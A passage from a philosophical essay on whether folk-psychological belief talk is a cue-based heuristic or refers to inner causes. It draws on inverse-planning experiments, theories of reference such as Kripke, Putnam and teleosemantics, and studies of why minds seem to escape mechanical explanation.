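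In one scenario from 2017, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this judge that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. A rule that people want whatever they walk towards couldn't produce these judgments, because there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

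Some invented numbers show how inverse planning produces it. Suppose the student could have any of the three favourites and could expect either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck in the far spot. The observer starts by treating the six combinations as equally likely. The probability that the student walks past the Korean truck is 0.9 if he thinks his favourite is behind the building and 0.1 otherwise. When he sees the Lebanese truck, the probability that he turns back is 0.9 if his favourite is Korean and 0.1 if it is Lebanese. If it is Mexican, the probability is 0.5, since either of the others could be his second choice.

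| Favourite | Expects in far spot | Walks past Korean | Turns back | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 58% |

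Dividing each product by their total, 0.78, gives the rounded figures in the last column. Adding the rows for each favourite gives 64 per cent for Mexican, 23 for Korean and 13 for Lebanese, the same order that people gave. The probability that he expected the Mexican truck is 71 per cent.

If the observer had stopped watching when the student reached the corner, Mexican and Lebanese would each have had about a 45 per cent chance of being his favourite, and he would have been equally likely to expect either truck. When the student turns back, the observer learns about both his tastes and his earlier belief from the same few steps. Davidson thought that a belief and a desire explain an action together, and in this calculation the observer also has to infer them together.

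The model that Baker and colleagues tested also covers what the student sees. If *S* is the situation, *P* is what he perceives, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are his beliefs before and after he perceives it, the rule for a single action becomes:

> Pr(*B*₀, *B*₁, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

The four factors on the right-hand side are, from right to left, how likely those beliefs, desires and circumstances were to begin with, what he would see in that situation, how that would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. The model also gives every step a small penalty, so walking a long way is evidence of a strong desire. It assumes that he is more likely to choose better actions, but not that he always chooses the best one.

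### How well the model matches people's judgements

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations like the one above. After each, the participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. The researchers compared the ratings with the model's in 73 scenarios. In the second experiment, 176 people saw someone search for the best of three food carts. They knew which carts he preferred but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to work out each cart's position from his route.

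The researchers also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the person in the animation already knew where everything was. Another ignored the effort of walking. The third was a cue rule that went directly from movements to ratings, without using beliefs or desires. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts are |
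|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cue rule | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the cue rule did just as well on beliefs, where one would most expect a model of the mind to have the advantage. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue rule's belief ratings mostly fell into two clusters, so it captured the broad difference between scenarios but little of the variation within them. They also had to fit the cue rule separately to each experiment, with 10 adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second. The full model had one main adjustable setting, and it worked in the second experiment although they hadn't designed it for that kind of problem.

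This is good evidence against the simple cue rule they tested, but a richer rule trained on many more examples might do better. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may speed up routine judgements with something like the deep networks used in computer vision, which learn to go straight from an image to an answer.

The experiments also made inverse planning easier than usual. The display showed what the student could see at each step, the researchers asked participants directly about his beliefs, and they left out five scenarios in which his behaviour made no rational sense. Under those conditions, people's answers looked like the results of inverse planning. Nobody prompts the neighbour to consider what the woman thinks, and he may not be particularly interested in it.

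*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) reports an experiment on which beliefs people choose to mention. Participants watched a character collect keys from boxes to reach a goal, then ranked statements about what the character believed was in the boxes. The researchers compared three possible predictors of the rankings: how accurate a statement was, how informative it was, and how far the belief helped to cause the character's actions. Accuracy and informativeness together predicted the rankings reasonably well, but causal relevance was the best single predictor. The participants seem to have treated beliefs as causes, at least when they had a list of beliefs to choose from. A rule that merely matched movements with labels would give them no reason to prefer one true label to another.

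### What it means to have a place for belief

A cue rule can give the right answer without representing an inner state. The neighbour could learn to say "she expects rain" whenever someone looks at a grey sky and picks up an umbrella, without understanding the phrase. If all mind-reading worked like this, the word "belief" would be a label for certain kinds of scene, and Bakker could reasonably ask why anyone would look for its counterpart in a brain.

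Inverse planning requires such a state. In the formula, *B* stands for something in the student that depends on what he has seen and what he thought before, and combines with his desires to produce his next step. Baker and colleagues say that these causal roles define the concept of belief. This matches Lewis's account of how mental words get their meaning, since the observer in effect supposes that the student has some state with these causes and effects. If ordinary people reason like this, they are at least trying to refer to an inner cause.

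People can reason in a sophisticated way about a belief that doesn't exist. The student in the animation was a small triangle that the experimenters moved around a grid. It believed nothing, so people who reasoned about its beliefs were no more in touch with a real belief than Heider and Simmel's students were. Baker and colleagues also point out that people may assume others behave rationally when they don't, so the researchers' model could be right about observers and still be wrong about the people they observe.

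The variable *B* also contains no neuroscience, and would be the same if the student had silicon chips in his head, or a soul. Bakker could therefore say that inverse planning is just a more elaborate heuristic, since it predicts the student without tracking what his brain is doing. But unlike someone with a fixed rule from cues to an answer, an inverse planner can deal with a new building or a new arrangement of trucks, because she works out what would happen there. If her reasoning is still a heuristic because it leaves out the lower-level machinery, then so is an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge, which leaves out the atoms, and calling folk psychology a heuristic doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

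It is also uncertain whether people have anything like *B* in their heads. Baker and colleagues present inverse planning as a theory at Marr's computational level. It describes which judgements people reach and why those judgements make sense, but leaves open the steps by which people reach them. For example, an observer might guess the student's tastes first and then go back to his beliefs, without considering all the combinations. *Inference from Social Evaluation*, which models how people judge praise and blame, also acknowledges that participants may have used shortcuts, although its models capture much of the variation in their judgements. A good fit is therefore some evidence that observers represent beliefs, and the evidence is stronger when the fit extends to new kinds of problem.

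### When people bother with beliefs

Considering every combination of belief and desire is a lot of work, and people often seem to avoid it. The experiments in *Is belief reasoning automatic?* measured how quickly adults answered questions about a scene in which someone had a belief about where an object was. They took longer to answer an unexpected question about the belief than a question about where the object really was. The difference disappeared when the experimenters had told them to keep track of the belief. So they were able to track it, but apparently didn't until they had a reason to.

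But other experiments suggest that people track beliefs even when they don't need to. In 2010 Ágnes Kovács and her colleagues asked adults to press a button if they saw a ball. They were quicker when a bystander on the screen believed the ball was there, though the bystander's belief had nothing to do with the task. Psychologists still dispute whether such effects come from tracking beliefs or from something simpler, such as where the display draws people's attention.

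In the preprint *Belief Neglect*, Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman asked when people make full inferences about other minds and when they use an approximation. Participants ignored other people's beliefs when they could predict behaviour without them. This seemed to be the default, since participants considered beliefs only after training on a task that required it. The researchers see this as a sensible way to save effort, because routine behaviour seldom depends on unusual beliefs.

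That finding supports Bakker's claim that people use shortcuts in everyday life, but he describes a different shortcut. He thinks people attribute beliefs to avoid dealing with the brain, whereas these participants made predictions without considering beliefs. They were more like John, who predicts that Betty will stop at the red light because drivers usually do, so the finding also weakens Fodor's argument from success. But Fodor's best examples are cases where the routine prediction would be wrong, and people do seem able to use something better in those cases.

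The two methods may also be connected. A driver who has often worked out what someone at the kerb is about to do may come to see it at a glance, as an experienced chess player sees a good move without calculating. Her judgement would then be quick and depend on a few cues, but it would have started from a model of what pedestrians know and want, and she could go back to that model if one did something odd. Bakker's first premise is therefore right about much of daily life, but as a claim about all mind-reading it doesn't fit the evidence that people can do more than rely on simple cues when a task requires it.

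Experiments could settle more of this by separating the cues from the beliefs they usually go with. Baker and colleagues imagine putting a window in the wall that hides the far parking spot. Their model predicts that the student will sometimes go to the window first, if it is closer than the corner, to see which truck is there. An observer who thinks about what the student knows should understand this detour the first time she sees it. An observer who has only learned that people want what they move towards would think he wanted the window, and would need more examples to learn otherwise.

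The training in *Belief Neglect* suggests another test. Participants who learned to consider beliefs in one game could then play a second game with different rules and visible cues. If they still took beliefs into account, they would probably be using a general model that they already had but had not been using before the training. If they had to start again, they may have learned only some new cues from the first game.

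## Whether a shortcut can refer to the processes it ignores

Even if all the experiments had supported Bakker, and people attributed beliefs only by simple rules that lead from cues to labels, the neighbour's words could still refer to something inside the woman with the umbrella, just as the patient can talk about her appendix without knowing what it does.

Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, distinguishes the act of reading minds from the language people use when they do it, which philosophers often conflate. Bakker's claims about cues mostly concern the act. But it is words, or the thoughts they express, that refer to things, and speakers can use words they barely understand. Hartner mentions people who call Alzheimer's disease "Old-timer's Disease". They may know almost nothing about the illness, but a doctor would know what they were talking about. Whether "belief" can likewise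 refer to something its speakers barely understand depends on how words get their referents, which philosophers dispute.

### Descriptions and histories

Eliminativists such as Churchland argue that folk psychology is false and conclude that beliefs don't exist. Stich and Ravenscroft find it unclear how this follows. A false theory can be about real things, as Ptolemy's theory of the planets was.

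In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) identify the missing premise as a description theory of reference. On such a theory, competent speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever uniquely or best satisfies that description. If nothing satisfies it well enough, the word refers to nothing. Lewis's definition of mental terms is one such theory.

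On a description theory, errors in a description can stop it from referring, but omissions don't. "The woman at number 12" leaves out nearly everything about the woman and still picks her out. A speaker who adds that she is a dentist and has two sons has two more chances to be wrong. So when folk psychology leaves out mechanism, it leaves out the part of the description that ordinary people would have been most likely to get wrong. Bakker needs the further claim that people describe beliefs falsely. He does make that claim, since he thinks people take minds to stand outside the natural order. But then it is the error that undermines reference, and neglect only explains how people came to make it.

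In the early 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words don't get their referents from descriptions. On their causal-historical account, someone introduces a word for a particular thing and other people pick it up from her. The word keeps referring to that thing as long as a suitable chain of borrowing leads back to its introduction. Kripke's best-known example is about people who know only that the mathematician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the example, a man called Schmidt actually wrote the proof and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. A description theory implies that these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", but Kripke thought it obvious that they still refer to Gödel.

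Putnam applied the idea to words for substances. In 1750 English speakers knew water as the clear liquid in rivers and rain, and nobody knew that it was H₂O. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes the same but has a different composition. People on both planets would have described "water" in the same way, but he held that each group's word referred to its own liquid. If he is right, English speakers in 1750 were already referring to H₂O when they said "water".

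In 1988 the philosopher William Lycan used this account to defend the existence of beliefs. In a passage that Mallon and colleagues quote, he says he would happily give up large parts of the commonsense view of belief and decide that "we were just wrong about a lot of things", without concluding that people had stopped talking about belief. On Lycan's view, the words of folk psychology would still refer to the same things even if folk psychology were massively wrong.

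But Lycan's defence needs a first use that fixes what the word refers to and so starts the chain. Someone could name water by pointing to a sample of it, but nobody could point to a belief that way. Whoever first used a word for belief saw what people did and said, and "whatever lies behind this" could mean a muscle, a brain or an upbringing. She needed some idea of the kind of thing she was naming, so the word's reference still depended partly on a description.

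Without that restriction, a causal theory would make reference too easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, James Cornman took the philosopher Richard Rorty to hold that talk about sensations refers to brain states much as talk about Zeus's thunderbolts refers to electrical discharges. The entry calls this view of reference questionable and adds that it makes eliminativism hard to distinguish from the view that sensations simply are brain states. Electrical discharges did cause the Greeks to talk about Zeus's thunderbolts. If that were enough for reference, almost any word that people use in response to real events would refer, and even "phlogiston" would name something.

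### The tracking argument

Other philosophers focus less on what speakers say about a thing, or where they got the word, than on what the word or thought correlates with. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a signal carries the information that something is so if, given the signal, it is certain to be so. Defenders of teleological theories appeal instead to a thing's function, which they usually take to be the effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, one of whose functions is to secrete melatonin. A gland can have that function and fail to perform it, just as a sign can have the function of indicating something and indicate it wrongly.

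These theories seem to turn Bakker's argument against him:

1. People attribute beliefs on the basis of cues.
2. The cues work because they correlate with what is happening in the brain.
3. A term refers to what its use reliably tracks, or to what selection shaped its use to track.
4. So mental terms refer to something happening in the brain.

Bakker himself makes the claims about cues and correlation. In *Flies, Frogs, and Fishhooks* (2018), he says that terms such as "about" work by "relying on causal correlations to the systems requiring solution". So his opponent needs to add only a theory of reference.

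The alarm calls of vervet monkeys show how a sign could refer to something its users know little about. *Teleosemantics* describes three calls that vervets in Kenya give, for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes them run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. According to the theory, a call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive. If a monkey glimpses a harmless antelope and gives the leopard call, the call still means a leopard, so it is false. The call has this meaning even though no vervet knows anything about a leopard's anatomy. If "she believes it will rain" works like a leopard call, the neighbour could refer to a state of the woman's brain without knowing that she has a brain.

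### What the cues track

The weak point of this argument is the phrase "something happening in the brain". The cues correlate with a brain state because they are at one end of a chain of causes, but they also correlate with everything else on the chain. When the neighbour says that the woman expects rain, the sky is usually grey and her hand is usually on an umbrella. She would usually also do and say many other things typical of people who expect rain.

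We can't choose among these from correlation alone. Suppose the neighbour says "she believes it will rain" on 100 mornings. On 90 of them, the woman is in the internal state that grey skies and forecasts produce. On the other ten, she doesn't expect rain and is carrying the umbrella only to return it to her sister.

| What his words might track | Mornings when it is present |
|---|---|
| Her hand on the umbrella | 100 |
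| A grey sky | 95 |
| The internal state | 90 |
| The whole pattern of behaviour and dispositions | 90 |
| Either the internal state or an umbrella to return | 100 |

If words referred to whatever they correlated with most reliably, the neighbour would be talking about her hand. He would also be right on all 100 mornings, although he was wrong on ten. The last row shows what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Any sign correlates perfectly with a list of all the things that set it off, so no use of a sign could be a mistake if reference depended only on correlation.

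Function rules out some of the candidates. With the vervets, what matters is how they respond to the call, so with the neighbour we can ask how he uses his judgement. He expects the woman to have the umbrella at the bus stop, to bring in her washing, and to leave the umbrella at home if she hears a better forecast. He couldn't predict what she will do about the washing from the grip of her hand, or from the grey sky alone, since she might not have noticed it. He needs to have detected something about her that lasts after she turns the corner and affects many different actions.

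That leaves the internal state and the whole pattern, which are present on the same 90 mornings. If the two always went together, natural selection couldn't have favoured people who tracked one over people who tracked the other. The frog that snaps at flies raises the same difficulty, since small dark things and food nearly always went together in the ponds where frogs evolved. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* claims that a teleological theory can solve this problem by combining the best features of two existing accounts, one of them Ruth Millikan's. But the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The writer disagreed with their pessimism and thought the theories had made important progress.

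Dewhurst, who takes folk psychology to describe whole people, would choose the pattern. He points out that one mental function typically activates many brain structures, and one structure takes part in many functions. Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested restoring a neat match by giving regions broader labels, such as "sensorimotor integration" for the fusiform region that helps with reading and much else. Critics answered that such broad labels explain very little. The lack of a neat match is good evidence that "belief" doesn't name the activity of a single region, but a belief could still be a state spread across many regions, which the inner-cause view allows.

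What speakers have in mind can also help to choose between the internal state and the pattern as the referent. People who reason like the inverse planners in Baker's experiments are trying to name an inner cause, so for them the internal state is the better candidate. But appealing to what speakers have in mind adds a description to the tracking theory, just as Lycan has to add one to the causal theory.

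If people had only rules leading from cues to labels, as Bakker claims, they would have no idea of an inner cause, and nothing would make the internal state the referent of "belief" instead of the pattern. The word would then be indeterminate, with two or more real things as equally good candidates, but it wouldn't be empty as "phlogiston" is. The evidence that people can think about beliefs in a richer way when a task requires it makes the internal state a somewhat better candidate.

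### Bakker's answer

Bakker would reject the step from tracking to reference. As a boy, he hunted frogs with friends, who swung a fishhook on a line over the edge of a pond. The boys said the frogs struck at it because they were too stupid to tell hooks from flies. A biologist would say that frog vision evolved to catch flies using as few resources as possible. The frogs' ancestors never met fishhooks, so natural selection hadn't weeded out the frogs that couldn't tell the difference.

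Millikan built her theory of meaning on the observation that biologists also talk about what things are for. If the proper function of the frog's visual system is to catch flies, then snapping at a hook is a mistake, and nature contains a standard that the frog failed to meet. Bakker objects that biologists' talk of functions doesn't show that biology contains any right and wrong. In his view, words such as "for" and "about" are shortcuts that let people, including children, deal with animals without knowing anything about how they work. He thinks Millikan has mistaken one of these shortcuts for a feature of the world.

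This reply would block the tracking argument, but it would also make it hard for Bakker to say that mental terms fail to refer, because "refers" is as much a shortcut as "about". If nobody can learn anything about nature from the claim that "belief" refers to a brain state, the same is true of the claim that it refers to nothing. Bakker could drop both claims and say only that certain cues correlate with certain brain activity, and that people who use them manage well enough. That position is consistent, but it gives him no objection to a neuroscientist who finds the correlated brain state and calls it a belief.

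He also argues that attempts to explain meaning in natural terms have a poor record. Philosophers have debated Millikan's theory since the 1980s without finding ways to test it, and Bakker quotes Uriah Kriegel's verdict that the whole project has "all the hallmarks of a degenerating research program". This is a reason to doubt that anyone has a correct theory of reference, but a much weaker reason to doubt that words refer, since people talked about rivers before anyone had such a theory.

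### Water, phlogiston, fever and sunrise

Without an agreed theory, it helps to compare "belief" with words whose history is known. In each case, people were badly wrong about what they were describing.

| Word | What people got wrong | What the word named | "Belief" would be similar if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | They took it for an element | H₂O | One kind of internal state lay behind nearly all the cases |
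| Phlogiston | They thought burning things released it | Nothing | Nothing in people did anything like the job of a belief |
| Fever | Many physicians took it for a disease in itself | A raised body temperature, which many diseases cause | A real condition of the person had different causes in different cases |
| Sunrise | They thought the sun climbed past a stationary Earth | The sun's coming into view as the Earth turns | People used the word truly but had a false picture of what was going on |

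Churchland compared beliefs to phlogiston, which doesn't exist, but at least one other term in phlogiston theory did refer to something real. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, collected oxygen and called it "dephlogisticated air". His theory of the gas was wrong, but much of what he said about it was true. Lewis's rule that the terms of a theory all refer or all fail to refer looks too strict for such cases, and "desire" or "pain" might refer even if "belief" did not.

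The comparison with water is the most demanding, because it would require the woman, her brother and everyone else who expects rain to share one kind of internal state. The comparison with fever requires less. A doctor with a thermometer can establish that a patient has a fever before she knows whether malaria or pneumonia caused it. A pattern theorist also says that people can have the same belief for different internal reasons, but a fever is inside the patient and makes her sweat. If beliefs are like fevers, they could be inner causes even though no single mechanism produces them all.

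Bakker's own account of folk psychology fits "sunrise" best. Astronomers are right when they say that the sun rose at 6.40, and people can plan their mornings by it, but nobody would learn how the solar system works by thinking harder about the rising. "Sunrise" still refers to an event, which involves the sun, the Earth and a place on its surface, so nobody could find it by examining the sun alone. If "belief" is like this, Bakker is right to warn people against looking for beliefs inside the head, but the neighbour can still be right that the woman has one.

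### Stich's change of mind

Stephen Stich, once a leading eliminativist, argued for the view in a 1983 book. Dewhurst reports that Stich later gave it up because of Lycan's point about reference. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich argued that even finding the correct theory of reference wouldn't settle whether beliefs exist.

His objection is easiest to see with a place name. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to a region on the African mainland, but people now use it for the island. Suppose a philosopher defines reference as the relation between a word and whatever people first used it for. Her definition implies that "Madagascar" refers to part of the mainland, but nobody should conclude that Madagascar is part of the mainland. The relation she describes is real, but it is the wrong one for working out where Madagascar is, and she could discover that only because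 she already knew where the island was.

Arguments from reference to the existence of beliefs have the same gap. Suppose a philosopher shows that "belief" stands in her favoured causal relation to some brain state. To conclude that there are beliefs, she also has to show that the word stands in that relation only to beliefs, and it is hard to see how she could do that without already knowing whether there are any. Michael Bishop and Stich made this criticism of eliminativists in 1998, and doubted that anyone could defend the extra premise. When scientists abandon a theory, they sometimes say that the things it described never existed, and sometimes that people were wrong about them. Chemists dropped "phlogiston", but physicists kept "atom", which originally meant something uncuttable, even after they had learned to split atoms. Stich came to suspect that there may be no rule for deciding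 between these responses.

Stich's 2009 paper with Ron Mallon, Edouard Machery and Shaun Nichols objects to these arguments on different grounds. Philosophers test theories of reference mainly against intuitions about cases like Gödel's. In experiments published in 2004, the four researchers gave versions of such cases, in English, to Americans and to students at the University of Hong Kong. For every version, most of the Americans agreed with Kripke, while most of the Hong Kong students said that the speaker was talking about the man who had really proved the theorem. Each group was also divided, and for one version as many as 45 per cent of the Americans sided with the description theory.

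Mallon and colleagues ask what would follow if intuitions about "belief" varied in the same way. The word might refer by description when some people use it and by its causal history when others do. If folk psychology were also badly false, one person could truly say "beliefs do not exist" while another truly said "beliefs do exist". They would not contradict each other, just as a man in New York who says on the phone that it is noon does not contradict a woman in Paris who says that it isn't. But nobody has checked their own intuitions about more than a few of the relevant cases, so nobody would know which group they belonged to. Two philosophers could argue about whether beliefs exist without knowing whether they disagreed. Mallon and colleagues find this absurd, and they advise philosophers to give up arguments from reference altogether.

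The experiments only weakly support such a sweeping conclusion. They concern proper names, and Mallon and colleagues call the results preliminary and say other kinds of word still need testing. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson argue in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* that the Gödel case doesn't really bear on the choice between description theories and causal-historical ones, which requires quite different data. Andow argues in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism* that philosophers can keep using intuitions that vary without having to accept that a word refers differently for different groups. Stich's earlier objection is stronger because it would hold even if everyone agreed about the Gödel case.

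That objection works against both sides. Lycan can't establish that beliefs exist by citing Putnam, nor can an eliminativist establish that they don't by citing Lewis. Both would have to find out what is in people's heads and how closely it resembles what people say about beliefs. Most people will agree on whether to call what they find "beliefs" if the resemblance is very close or very poor, but if it is middling, the choice of word may be partly a matter of convenience.

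### What a name leaves out

If neuroscientists found a state that fitted, and everyone agreed that "belief" had named it all along, the neighbour would have been talking about the woman's brain for years. He still couldn't have said which cells were involved, how the forecast changed their activity, or what a stroke would do to them.

Bakker's warning about reflection would therefore still hold. Likewise, nobody could have discovered hydrogen by thinking about the word "water". A physician in 1700 who said that his patient had a fever was often right, and the word named a real state of her body, even if he then bled her to cure it.

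## Why minds seem to be exceptions to mechanical explanation

Most people have little idea how an appendix or a refrigerator works, but they assume that somebody could find out. Many of them doubt, however, that any account of parts and causes could fully explain a decision or falling in love. Bakker thinks they doubt this because they lack information about what goes on in their heads and don't notice that they lack it. If he is right, the doubt can be explained without supposing that minds really are exceptions.

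### Aristotle's stars

Bakker compares theories of the mind with ancient astronomy. Aristotle argued that the Earth stood still. If it moved, he reasoned, the stars should change position relative to one another, as trees do when a traveller walks past them, but nobody had ever seen this happen. According to Conscious Entities' *Scott’s Aliens*, a commentary on Bakker's argument, Bakker considers this rather good reasoning.

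The stars do shift, but they are so far away that even the nearest one beyond the sun moves by less than two seconds of arc over a year. The naked eye can't make out much less than sixty. Friedrich Bessel first measured such a shift in 1838, with a telescope. Aristotle couldn't have known that the shift was too small for him to see, so he concluded that there wasn't one.

Aristotle also took the heavens to be a different kind of thing from the Earth. Near the ground, things fall, stop moving and decay, but the stars seemed to circle forever without wearing out. He concluded that they were made of a fifth element whose nature was to move in circles. Part of the difference he saw was in how closely he could observe them, since he could break open a stone but could see a star only as a point of light.

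Bakker thinks philosophers have made the same mistake about minds. When the neighbour says the woman took her umbrella because she expected rain, he gives a reason and leaves out everything her neurons did. She does the same when she thinks about her own decision. The reason seems to have no mechanism behind it because neither of them has any information about the mechanism, or any sign that this information is missing. Similarly, people don't see a black border where their visual field ends, and they need a test to find out where the edge is.

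### What the aliens would think

In "On Alien Philosophy", Bakker makes three predictions about his imaginary aliens. They would assume that thinking is a single capacity, because they couldn't tell by introspection which of many systems was at work. The things they posited to explain behaviour would seem insubstantial and outside the causal order, as human beliefs do, since nobody can say what a belief weighs or what it is next to. And they would take whatever they gathered from reflection to be enough for a theory of the mind, a mistake Bakker calls a sufficiency error.

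The history of human philosophy only partly fits these predictions. Descartes argued that the mind, unlike the body, has no parts. But Plato divided the soul into three, because he noticed, without any information about brains, that a thirsty man can want to drink and refuse to drink at the same time. Bakker also knew this history when he made his predictions, so they test his theory no better than his account of the free-will debate does.

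Psychologists have better evidence for sufficiency errors. In *The inherence heuristic*, which Bakker cites, Cimpian and Salomon describe how people explain familiar patterns, such as drinking orange juice at breakfast. They propose that people first search quickly for relevant facts that are easy to recall. These are mostly facts about the things themselves, for instance that orange juice smells refreshing. They then fit those facts into a story, which is easier when there are fewer of them. The history of the custom rarely comes to mind, although Californian fruit growers, who had too many oranges to sell in the early twentieth century, did much to create it through advertising.

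This is a good model of how people can leave out causes and feel that nothing is missing. But people who overlook the advertising don't conclude that breakfast is outside the natural order. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people greatly overestimate how well they understand zips and flush toilets, yet nobody thinks those are exempt from mechanics. So a sufficiency error can't be the whole explanation. People who can't explain how a zip works still know that it has teeth, whereas "she expected rain" mentions no parts. Bakker therefore also needs his point about thinness, and he needs to show that people move from "I can't find any parts in this" to "this has no parts".

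### A brain without a face

In *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2012) offer a more specific account of why physical theories of consciousness seem to leave something out, a problem philosophers call the explanatory gap. They argue that people have two ways of deciding whether something has experiences. One is automatic and responds to cues such as eyes, which they had already studied by measuring reaction times. The other is slow, deliberate reasoning.

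When someone sees a child crying over a cut knee, an automatic process and deliberate reasoning both lead her to conclude that the child is in pain. Now suppose she instead reads that nerve fibres in the child's leg are firing and that activity is spreading through the child's cortex. She can work out from this that the child is in pain. But the description doesn't mention eyes or crying, so the automatic process doesn't respond. She reaches the conclusion without her usual conviction, and feels that the description leaves out the pain.

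This would explain why redefining consciousness doesn't remove the sense of an explanatory gap. *Explaining the gap intuition* (2012) points out that people can close other explanatory gaps by tightening or dropping a concept. If "water" just means H₂O, for example, the facts about H₂O settle the facts about water. With consciousness, the gap seems to remain even when someone has worked out a concept that physical facts would satisfy. A new definition changes how people reason, but there is no obvious reason why it should affect an automatic response to faces.

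The account explains a person's own experience less well. A woman with a toothache doesn't need cues such as eyes to know she is in pain, yet a description of her own nerves will still seem to her to leave out the ache. For other people's pain, researchers could test the account by showing participants a patient's brain scan and showing only some of them the patient's face beside it. If the scan seemed equally incomplete to both groups, the missing cues would probably not be why it seems incomplete.

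The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano uses "attention" to mean the process by which a brain constantly selects a few signals to process in depth and suppresses the rest. The brain also has to control this process, and controlling a complicated process is easier with a simplified model of it. To move an arm, for example, the brain uses a rough model of the arm's shape and position that contains nothing about individual muscle fibres. Graziano proposes that the brain has a similar model of its own attention, which he calls the attention schema.

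Suppose a man is looking at an apple. Signals about the apple have won a competition among millions of neurons, but his attention schema leaves out the neurons and the competition. It describes something simpler, a self that somehow has hold of the apple without touching it. When he says that he is aware of the apple and that his awareness doesn't seem physical, he is reporting what the schema contains. The theory implies that people control their attention less well when they are unaware of what has drawn it, and Graziano and his colleagues have reported experiments that support this.

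Graziano and Bakker agree that people have too little information about their own brains and don't realize it. But Graziano also specifies which process people misdescribe and how the misdescription is useful. His theory implies that "awareness" refers to something, because an inaccurate model of attention is still a model of attention, and Lewis allowed that a word can name a thing that fits its description imperfectly. Bakker couldn't make this argument, because he denies that anything in a brain is about anything else.

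### What people think science cannot explain

In 1975 the American senator William Proxmire gave Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues a mock award for wasting public money on research into love. *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (Gottlieb and Lombrozo, 2018) uses this episode to introduce six studies of what people think science can't explain about the mind, and why they think so.

In the first study, 317 Americans recruited online were asked about 46 psychological phenomena, from reaching for objects to falling in love. They said on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one, and whether that idea made them uncomfortable. Each participant then rated all 46 for one other feature, such as complexity. The next three studies each split one of the vaguer features into parts. The table shows the correlation, across the 46 phenomena, between each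 feature and the belief that science could explain them.

| Feature of the phenomenon | People in the study | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of what makes humans exceptional | 122 | −0.79 |
| Only the person herself can truly know she is experiencing it | 218 | −0.73 |
| She can know about it by introspection | 218 | −0.69 |
| There is a feeling of what it is like | 218 | −0.64 |
| Only humans can do it | 122 | −0.54 |
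| People have conscious will over it | 317 | −0.39 |
| It is complex | 317 | −0.06 |
| It indicates abnormal functioning | 317 | 0.32 |

Complexity made almost no difference, so people don't seem to think that love is too complicated for scientists to explain. This fits Bakker's view that people have no sense of the complexity they are leaving out. Private access mattered much more, and it was the most important of the three features related to introspection when Gottlieb and Lombrozo analysed them together. The last two studies used 92 phenomena and found much the same. One tested 299 Berkeley students who had taken an average of four psychology courses. Those who had taken more courses were no more likely to think that science could explain the mind.

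Other results are less favourable to Bakker. Choices are one of his main examples, but conscious will had a weaker relation to the ratings than private access did. The largest correlation was with human exceptionalism, and people's ratings of what science could explain followed their ratings of comfort very closely (0.92). People may be protecting something they value, a motive unrelated to missing information. The average rating in the last two studies was about 4.8 out of 7, slightly on the side of science. Participants thought some mental phenomena were harder for science to explain than others, but few can have thought the whole mind was beyond science.

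People who say that science will never fully explain a private feeling may have a good reason. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, separates two difficulties. A theory of consciousness might be correct and still fail to give anyone a satisfying sense of understanding. It might also be hard to tell which theory is correct, because scientists have such limited access to what they are trying to explain. People who doubt that science can explain a feeling may have the second difficulty in mind, which would be a sensible worry about evidence rather than the result of an illusion.

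Cruz and Mata (2026), in *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, asked people whether various phenomena came from the brain or from the soul or spirit, and compared fast answers with slow ones. For phenomena that people associate with strong personal feeling, such as falling in love, fast answers leaned more towards the soul than slow ones did. For others, such as reading a map, speed made no difference. People were also more likely to think science could explain a phenomenon if they thought it came from the brain, and an experiment supported the idea that the first belief influences the second.

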